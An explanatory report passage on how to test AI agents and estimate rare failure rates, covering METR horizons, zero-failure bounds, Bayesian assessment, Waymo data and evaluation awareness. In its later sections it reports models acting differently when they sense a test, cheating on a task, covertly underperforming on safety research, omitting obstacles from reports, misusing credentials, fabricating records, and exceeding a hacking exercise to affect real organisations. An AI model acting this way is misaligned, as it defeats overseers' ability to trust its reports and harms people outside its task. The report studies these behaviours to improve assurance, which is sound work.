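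GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others, which suggests that such differences between tasks explain much of the pattern. Failures concentrated in particular tasks are easier to work around than scattered ones, but only if people can identify the hard tasks beforehand. If they can't, giving the model only short tasks doesn't guarantee safety. Compared with Ord's original model, a flatter curve with the same 50% horizon means more success on very long tasks but more failures on short ones, which a company is likely to automate first.

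The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a constant risk of failure per minute of human time.

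### How far the ratio depends on METR's choices

Part of the tenfold ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the way METR fits its curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even these. A few such failures make the best fit much flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. To measure this effect, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results had only improved. Its 80% horizon rose to over two hours, which brought the ratio below 4.5.

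METR also tried other curves. The table gives approximate results for Opus 4.6, worked back from METR's published figures, each of which METR had corrected for noisy timings.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 10 |
| Standard curve with success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 15 min | 1 h 17 min | 9 |
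| Same steepness (β) for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 5 |

The last of these probably deserves the most weight. When METR left out groups of similar tasks and used each curve to predict the results on them, the curve with a shared steepness predicted them best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that it beat METR's standard curve on 11 of 12 measures.

Errors in the human timings also flatten the curve, because they put some successes and failures at the wrong task length. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true length. Correcting for these errors would reduce the standard ratio for Opus 4.6 to about six, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

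The ratio of ten is therefore too high to take at face value, but all of METR's alternatives in the table still give a ratio above Ord's original 3.1. There is good evidence that the curve is flatter than a constant hazard rate predicts, but only a poor estimate of how much flatter.

### Why the data cannot show a 99.9% horizon

Uncertainty about the curve matters far more at high success rates. For Opus 4.6, extending METR's standard curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 19 seconds, compared with ten minutes under a constant hazard rate. At 99.9%, a constant hazard rate gives one minute, while the standard curve gives about 0.4 seconds, which is shorter than any task in the suite. If success can never exceed 99.5%, as in one of METR's alternatives, there is no 99.9% horizon. Ord notes that the Weibull and METR's standard curve fit the data about equally well, yet the Weibull gives a 99%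 horizon one-twentieth as long.

The tests include too few attempts to distinguish between these answers. METR runs each agent about 1,000 times across all tasks, so an agent that succeeded 99.9% of the time on every task would fail about once. On a single task with six attempts, an agent with a 99% success rate has a 94% chance of passing them all, so it would usually look the same as one with a 99.9% rate. Faulty tasks also make small failure rates hard to measure. If one task in 228 had a broken scoring program, it would add about 0.4 percentage points to the measured failure rate, four times the failure rate of an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time.

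METR gives similar reasons for not publishing even a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to those at 50% and 80%. If they all doubled every 3.6 months, models would take almost three years to reach a 99.9% success rate on tasks they now complete 50% of the time, assuming a constant hazard rate. On METR's standard curve for Opus 4.6, it would take about five years. Predictions of safe autonomous operation based on horizon growth therefore depend on which curve they use.

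### Why software horizons do not transfer

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people, rather than a program, judged the whole result. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and using a computer through its graphical interface. Horizons in these fields also grew exponentially, but from different starting points, and METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

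Horizons vary widely even within AI research. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models and deliver their answers. Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

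Some of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster, in which case a job that counts as ten hours in METR's suite would count as one hour inside a company. After allowing for the full factor of ten, the extrapolated horizons are still three to four times too long, even though these companies do the kind of work that METR's tasks most resemble.

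An airline could learn even less from time horizons measured on software tasks. On METR's standard curve, Opus 4.6 would fail about 5% of software tasks that take a person five minutes. A clerk might also settle a refund in five minutes, but that work consists of reading a policy and dealing with a customer who may be mistaken or lying, so the airline can't infer from a software horizon whether its agent would fail more or less than 5% of the time.

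## How much testing shows that failures are rare

An airline can test its refund agent on past requests and count the mistakes. The number of requests it needs depends on the failure rate it wants to rule out, and can be very large even if the agent makes no mistakes.

### What a clean record rules out

If an agent fails on a fraction e of trials, independently, its chance of getting through N trials without a failure is (1 − e)ᴺ. Testers usually consider a failure rate ruled out, with 95% confidence, if an agent that bad would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out therefore satisfies

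(1 − e)ᴺ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − e is about −e when e is small, so

N ≈ 3/e

After ten clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. Ten correct refunds therefore don't rule out an agent that gets a quarter of refunds wrong. The table applies the same bound to the requirements worked out earlier.

| System | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
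|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| Chemical plant agent with a safety valve | 1 in 18,000 | 55,000 | 84,000 |
| Chemical plant agent alone | 1 in 36.5 million | 109 million | 168 million |
| Airliner, per flight hour | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

At 10,000 actions a day, testing the refund agent would take less than four hours. Testing the chemical plant agent would take 30 years, three times the ten-year period in which the owners will tolerate one catastrophe. An independent safety valve would cut this to less than six days, but engineers would also have to test the valve about 6,000 times to show that it fails at most once in 2,000.

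The 95% describes the test, not the chance that an agent that passes meets the requirement. Suppose a developer submits 14 versions of an agent, each of which fails slightly more often than the airline allows. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, so there is about an even chance that at least one passes.

A test that permits no mistakes also fails many good agents. An agent that fails half as often as the airline allows has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 actions without a mistake. The airline could instead run about 8,500 actions and accept up to ten mistakes, which gives the same 95% confidence. The good agent would then pass about three times in four. The airline has to set the number of permitted mistakes beforehand, because otherwise it could keep extending the test until the agent passed.

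### Why testing cannot reach the strictest requirements

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli explain why engineers can't validate the most critical software by testing alone. They consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and they can rarely afford more than ten.

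Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program they studied, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once 23 bugs were fixed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first and the remaining ones cause failures less and less often.

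The other shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority result. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Proving that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as proving that the whole system is reliable enough.

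The paper's conclusion that testing is infeasible applies to systems that must fail less than once in ten million hours. The chemical plant's limit of one catastrophe in 88,000 hours is far less strict, and running 30 test copies of its agent for a year could provide enough evidence that the agent meets it. So the paper is a strong argument against certifying an AI pilot by testing, but it does not show that testing is futile for most of the work companies now give to agents.

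Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took a different approach and calculated how much a failure-free period reveals about the future. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and the system then runs for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

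This is the average chance of survival over all possible failure rates, weighted toward the rates that better explain the clean period. After 1,000 clean hours, the system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. To have a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failure.

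An observer with good reasons for confidence before testing can justify a stronger claim, but the claim then rests mostly on those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who sees 1,000 hours of failure-free testing can give a system an even chance of running a million hours without failure only if they believed roughly that before the test began. A developer's past successes give only limited support for such a belief. If all n systems built with a method have been adequate, and the observer knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next one is adequate is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has an 8% chance of being inadequate.

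One solution is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a reactor needs more protection than that, its designers have to provide it by separate means. The valve at the chemical plant works on the same principle.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

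A Bayesian assessor can combine test results with other evidence about a system. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. However, few assessors could justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior they chose.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only the beliefs that an assessor can defend. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving vehicles. One of their examples is a vehicle that works in a restricted area, such as a farm, and may fail at most once in 1,000 miles. The method has four steps:

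1. The assessor states a belief that the evidence supports. Here, the assessor is 90% sure that the vehicle meets its designers' goal of at most one failure in 10,000 miles.
2. The assessor considers every prior that fits this belief. The 90% could be spread in any way over rates that meet the goal, and the other 10% over rates that miss it.
3. From these, the assessor takes the prior that leads to the least confidence. For a clean record, this prior puts the whole 90% at exactly one failure in 10,000 miles and the whole 10% just above one in 1,000. A vehicle that only barely misses the requirement is the hardest kind of unacceptable vehicle to expose.
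4. The assessor updates this prior with the test results.

After n clean miles, the assessor's confidence that the vehicle meets the requirement is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the initial belief (0.9), ε is the designers' goal (0.0001) and p is the required rate (0.001). A vehicle that just meets the goal has a 92% chance of completing 830 miles without a failure, and one that just misses the requirement has a 44% chance. The formula gives 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.044), or 95%. The zero-failure bound would need about 3,000 clean miles for the same level of confidence, though confidence there has its different, classical meaning.

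The reduction in required miles comes entirely from the assessor's initial belief. An assessor who is only 10% sure that the vehicle meets the goal needs about 5,700 failure-free miles, nearly twice the zero-failure bound. No amount of failure-free driving can justify claiming that the vehicle is better than its goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about failure rates below the goal.

The worst-case prior also depends on the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case chance that a system handles a given number of future demands correctly. A claim about future demands has a different worst-case prior from a claim about the failure rate. For the farm vehicle, their formula gives about a 90% chance of driving another 830 miles without failure, compared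 with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no opinion. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing one claim's worst-case prior for another gives results that are too optimistic.

A strong initial belief about a frontier model is harder to defend. For vehicles, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on a separate safety system that stops the vehicle when something goes wrong and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Nobody can verify a large language model that way. An airline would have to base its belief mainly on ordinary software around the model, such as code that blocks every refund above $500, but that code would not prevent a wrong refund of $60.

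### When tests are correlated

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the airline takes 50 past requests, writes 30 versions of each, and its agent handles all 1,500 correctly. If the agent always treats versions of the same request alike, the 1,500 tests are only as informative as 50, and the failure rate could be as high as 5.8% instead of 0.2%.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to allow for doubt about whether test results are independent. Its example is a nuclear safety system that must fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. If test results were perfectly correlated, the system would either pass every test or fail every test. A million passes would then be no better evidence than one, because a system with a failure rate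 of one in 10,000 would have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many were run.

If an assessor gives even a small probability to test results being positively correlated, their worst-case confidence in the system rises, peaks and then falls towards zero as clean results accumulate. A very long run of independent results is unlikely to be clean unless the system is almost perfect, so the assessor increasingly suspects that the tests are too easy or that whoever judges the results is missing failures.

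Confidence falls because the assessor keeps the suspicion and never investigates it, not because long tests are harmful. Salako and Zhao advise testers to look for such problems and rule them out. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that a record with a few failures can sometimes justify more confidence than one with none, presumably because isolated failures are evidence that the tests can detect failures and that failures do not cluster. Testers could get similar reassurance by planting known mistakes among the results and checking whether the judge catches them.

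### The evidence from self-driving cars

Companies' attempts to show that an AI system rarely causes serious harm are best documented for self-driving cars. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the zero-failure bound, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that.

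A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so it would probably fail the test. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take about five billion miles of driving, according to Zhao and colleagues' account of the RAND study.

The conservative Bayesian method can reduce these distances. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to conclude that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is 10% sure needs 476 million miles.

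A single death can undo much of this advantage. To show a rate of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the first assessor would need about 186 million miles with no deaths, but 3.9 billion miles with one. When there has been one death, the good cars in the worst-case prior are so close to perfect that they would almost never be involved in a death, so the death is strong evidence against the cars being good.

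Software updates also weaken the evidence. If the assessor is certain that a new version is no worse than the old one, all 69 million miles carry over. If the assessor is 99% certain, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than if the assessor started again with the original 90% belief about the new version. Developers replace frontier models every few months, so how much evidence carries over between models may matter as much as how long each one is tested.

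Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, now has a record long enough to compare with these figures. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Compared with average human drivers in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. That works out to about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

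Two other studies support the claim about injuries. A Waymo paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covers the first 56.7 million miles and reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, analysed about 50 million driverless miles in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It found that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure for injury crashes. Their overall crash rate was 68% lower, though only 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

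The record does not yet show that the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its 271.3 million miles fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, a figure that assumes no deaths. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the specification, but Waymo's comparisons include crashes no matter who was at fault. If it counts, the standard bound requires about 435 million miles. The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but this is an inference from one kind of crash to another.

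Waymo's human benchmarks also leave out freeways, and analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The miles also come from many versions of the software. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the streets where they operate, but much weaker evidence about freeways, new cities or the next version of the software.

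Most of this evidence arrived after the cars were carrying passengers without human drivers. In 2020 Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles, less than a tenth of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If regulators had first required statistical proof about deaths, the company might never have been able to supply it. Gathering evidence while the cars were in use was easier to justify because people would otherwise have driven many of those miles themselves, at a known risk, and because minor crashes gave early warning. An army that deploys an autonomous weapon may have neither advantage.

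### Why cheap tests do not settle the matter

Developers can reasonably object that an AI agent is much easier to test than a car. They can run thousands of copies at once on simulated tasks, and if each trial cost one cent, three billion would cost $30 million. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They also say they never meant to set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. But they point out that when trials are plentiful, more of the doubt is about the simulation and how testers judge its results.

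A simulation can leave out the cases that cause trouble. For example, if the simulated customers never dispute a decision, millions of trials without a failure will not show how often the agent mishandles disputes. An agent may also behave differently in a test than in real use for other reasons.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day in use, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. But they noted that testers also have to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

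If an automated judge misses half of all failures at random, the developer can compensate by running twice as many trials, but more trials will not help if the judge misses every failure of a certain type. For example, a judge that looks only at the final booking will never detect that an agent skips the identity check on one call in 1,000. A judge can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags one correct result in 10,000, a billion trials would produce 100,000 false alarms, and checking them at five minutes each would take one person about four working years.

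Test results are easiest to judge when a program can compare them with an answer key, as in many coding and database tasks, though the key can contain errors, as in tau-bench. Judging whether an agent has summarised a medical record fairly or identified a lawful target is much harder, so the number of useful tests for such tasks depends on how many results experts can review.

Simulated tests can still support the initial belief in conservative Bayesian inference. Zhao and colleagues treat simulation as one source of confidence before road testing begins. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than ten billion miles, 36 times Kalra and Paddock's figure, yet it bases its comparison with human drivers on real miles. Suppose the goal for the airline's agent is one failure in 5,000 actions, and simulations raise the airline's belief that the agent meets this goal from 50% to 90%. The airline then needs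 about 415 clean real actions for 95% confidence, instead of about 1,630. If simulations raised its belief to 95%, it would need no real tests under the formula, so the airline should limit how much confidence it takes from simulations until it sees how well they match real requests.

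## Whether test results hold in real use

An airline can test its refund agent to measure how often it fails. The measured rate applies to real customers only if the mix of requests stays the same, the agent behaves as it did in the test, nobody changes the agent afterwards, and no customer chooses requests to make it fail. If any of these assumptions is false, the real failure rate can be many times the measured one.

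### A different mix of cases

When a storm brings an airline more disputes, its AI agent's failure rate rises. Even a kind of request that is rare in the test can raise the failure rate if it becomes more common in real use. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of common requests and 20% of a rare kind, such as claims that involve two airlines. If the rare kind goes from 1% of requests in the test to 10% in real use, the overall failure rate rises from about 0.3% to about 2.1%. The airline could keep failures to 0.2% of requests only if the rare kind stayed below about 0.5% of requests.

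Testers can guard against this by measuring the failure rate for each kind of request separately, then recalculating the overall rate for any mix. Estimating a 20% failure rate to within four percentage points takes about 400 cases, and a tester sampling at random would need about 40,000 requests to find that many of the rare kind. Selecting those cases deliberately takes far less work, but testers can do this only for kinds of request that somebody has thought of.

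How much the mix matters depends on the product. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates it found served as the forecasts. After the new model's release, the team graded real conversations in the same way. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average.

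For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also found that changes in the mix of conversations alone would have put no forecast off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The largest error involved GPT-5.4 using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This happened 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations, 21 times the forecast. They attribute the error mostly to differences between the software that replayed the conversations and the live service. A forecast can therefore be badly wrong even when the test conversations have the same mix as real use.

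These were ordinary chats with successive versions of one product, so the mix of conversations changed slowly. The team excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, and it warns that the results may not hold when a model gains a new kind of tool. Conditions on an army's test range differ from those in a war much more than one month's chats differ from the next month's.

### When a model recognises a test

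Evaluation awareness is a model's suspicion, right or wrong, that it may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it an opportunity to break a rule.

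The figure is a good reason to doubt that a model's behaviour in such tests will carry over to real use, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary tasks. A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it, or believe it and still act as usual. Suspecting a test also doesn't enable a model to solve problems beyond its ability, so it is unlikely to inflate a score for difficult coding by much. It could more easily inflate a score for following rules, such as always checking a caller's identity, which the agent can do whenever it tries.

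Models can recognise ordinary tests too, but they seem to reason about them differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. In every group of tests, including coding and mathematics, it classed at least 98.9% of transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. When GPT-5.2 did the tasks itself, its reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation only in the alignment tests, in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, and never in the coding and mathematics tests.

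When a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, it can raise or lower the measured failure rate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat by taking a shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on one task. If the result is typical, a test that is obviously a test would understate Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold.

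Tests can also understate how well models behave in real use. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) describes an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The difference seemed to depend on how the models interpreted the test's purpose. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that it should resist malicious instructions, presumably because it took the warning for one of them.

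The researchers could only roughly match test cases to real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though its failure rates were wrong.

The error can go either way, so no standard correction will fix it, and developers have to measure the effect for each model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has not done this for Mythos 5.2. In the company's audits, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic reported little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

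A model can also think it is in a simulation when its actions are real. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the exercise and found that the model often concluded, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Such a belief can cause failures in real use, but it is hard to expose in an ordinary test because there the belief is true.

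The most promising remedy is to build tests from real work. When OpenAI replayed real conversations, three measures of awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. Agents are harder to test this way because they need tools, and an unreleased model with live tools could do the harm its testers want to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' replies. At first, a judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only network services. OpenAI expects newer models to notice flaws in simulations that fooled older models, so testers will have to keep improving the simulations.

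### When the system changes

A test covers one combination of model, instructions and tools, and companies change all three. They may not be able to tell how much difference a change has made. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that one version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten. Two equally capable versions could easily differ by that much through luck, although the later one also completed a second simulation that the earlier one never did.

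A new version of a model can be worse than the old one in some respects. In OpenAI's tests, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. An airline that relies on its agent to report stalled refunds would want to know this before upgrading.

Even a sensible-looking change to a model's instructions can make its behavior worse. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met about 16% of the hidden requirements in coding tasks presented as work on AI capabilities, but only about 10% in matching tasks presented as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol had not shown this gap. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by 50%. Removing a human reviewer also changes the system, so results recorded under human review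 do not describe how the agent performs alone.

How much of an old record still counts depends on the reasons for thinking that the new version resembles the old one. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, use a formula that treats an earlier estimate as though it came from a certain amount of new observation. Adapted to refunds, it is

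p = (m × p₀ + f) / (m + n)

where p₀ is the old version's failure rate, f is the number of failures in n requests by the new version, and m is the number of new requests that the old record is worth.

Suppose the old version failed on 0.15% of 10,000 requests, and the new one fails on six of its first 1,000. The airline must choose m, the number of requests the old record counts as. If m is 10,000, the estimated failure rate is 0.19%, just inside the airline's limit of 0.2%. If m is 2,000, the estimate is 0.3%, and if the airline ignores the old record, it is 0.6%, so whether the agent passes depends on m. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues acknowledge that such choices are very hard to make, and they calculate a range of results from a range of starting assumptions.

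The new results are strong enough evidence that the airline should stop relying on the old record. An agent as good as the old version would make six or more mistakes in fewer than 1 in 200 tests of 1,000 requests.

With ordinary software, engineers can often justify a high m by tracing which functions a change affects. Nobody can do that for a retrained language model, so the best argument usually rests on how much earlier updates changed the model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues tested the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. On average, this predicted the new rates about as well as replaying conversations did. But for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and replaying gave the closer forecast for eight of those. The old failure rate is a reasonable first estimate of the new one, but it is least useful when an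 update changes behaviour substantially.

After an update, the test remains more useful than its earlier results. The airline can run its old cases on the new version and examine any that produce different results. It can also still rely on its evidence about the ordinary code that blocks refunds above $500, if the update doesn't change that code.

### When someone chooses the inputs

A failure rate is an average over cases, but an adversary can look for the worst ones. An agent that fails on one request in 1,000 might fail every time on one wording. Random tests would seldom include that wording, but a fraudster who found it could use it repeatedly. If instead every wording has a 0.1% chance of working, a fraudster who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

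For this reason, testers measure resistance to attack separately. The startup Gray Swan tested models against 15 attacks that disguise malicious instructions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the chance of compromise ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates apply only to the attacks tested, and a new attack could succeed more often.

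Developers can also search for failures instead of sampling at random. OpenAI gives "auditor agents" a lot of computing power to vary a task, watch how a model responds and try again. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't measure how often it would happen in normal use.

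An adversary can also defeat a test by waiting. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers one who is able to interfere with an agent but leaves it alone until it has passed. The test results are then exactly what they would be if the adversary did not exist. If the agent goes on to do H tasks without inspection, the adversary can cause an expected number of extra failures of at least

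H × (v − p) × c

where v is the failure rate under attack, p is the normal rate, and c is the chance that an agent under no attack passes the test. With 10,000 tasks, a v of 5%, a p of 0.1% and a c of 95%, that comes to about 466 extra failures. A longer test does not reduce this number unless it also makes sound agents less likely to pass.

Singh tested the effect of interference in simulations of robots working together. After certification, the robots' commands brought them too close to each other in 34 of 36 episodes with interference, compared with between a fifth and a half of episodes without it. A reliability claim for an agent that faces adversaries therefore has to state what access they have. Limiting that access, or the damage a deceived agent can do, helps more than further random testing.

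### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, according to the zero-failure bound. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures from far fewer trials by getting more information from each query. They measured the probability that a query would produce a harmful reply, which they call its elicitation probability. This can take any value from 0 to 1, so it is more informative than recording whether a single reply was harmful. They calculated it from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful reply, or estimated it by sampling many replies.

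Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, gives reasons to expect that for large n

−ln Q(n) = c / nᵏ

so −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The team estimates c and k from the ten riskiest queries in a test, then extends the curve to the number of queries expected in real use.

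Suppose that in a test, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. If Q(n) is the threshold that one query in n exceeds, −ln Q(n) falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, as n rises from 100 to 1,000. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, the forecast is about 4.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

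The team tested the method on requests it had generated for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, but most of the probabilities were so small that the average absolute difference was under two percentage points.

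That accuracy is useful for deciding whether to fix a problem before release, but it is not enough to certify the chemical plant's agent, where a tenfold error could mean a catastrophe every year. Jones and colleagues also assume that real queries resemble the test queries. They did not study users who adapt to the model, and their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. If the test omits a dangerous kind of request, the curve does not account for that risk.

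Later researchers have looked for ways to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create an unsafe version of a model that gives harmful replies more often, and sample from that. They weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, so a harmful reply that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as one-thousandth of a reply. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would contain no harmful replies about 95% of the time.

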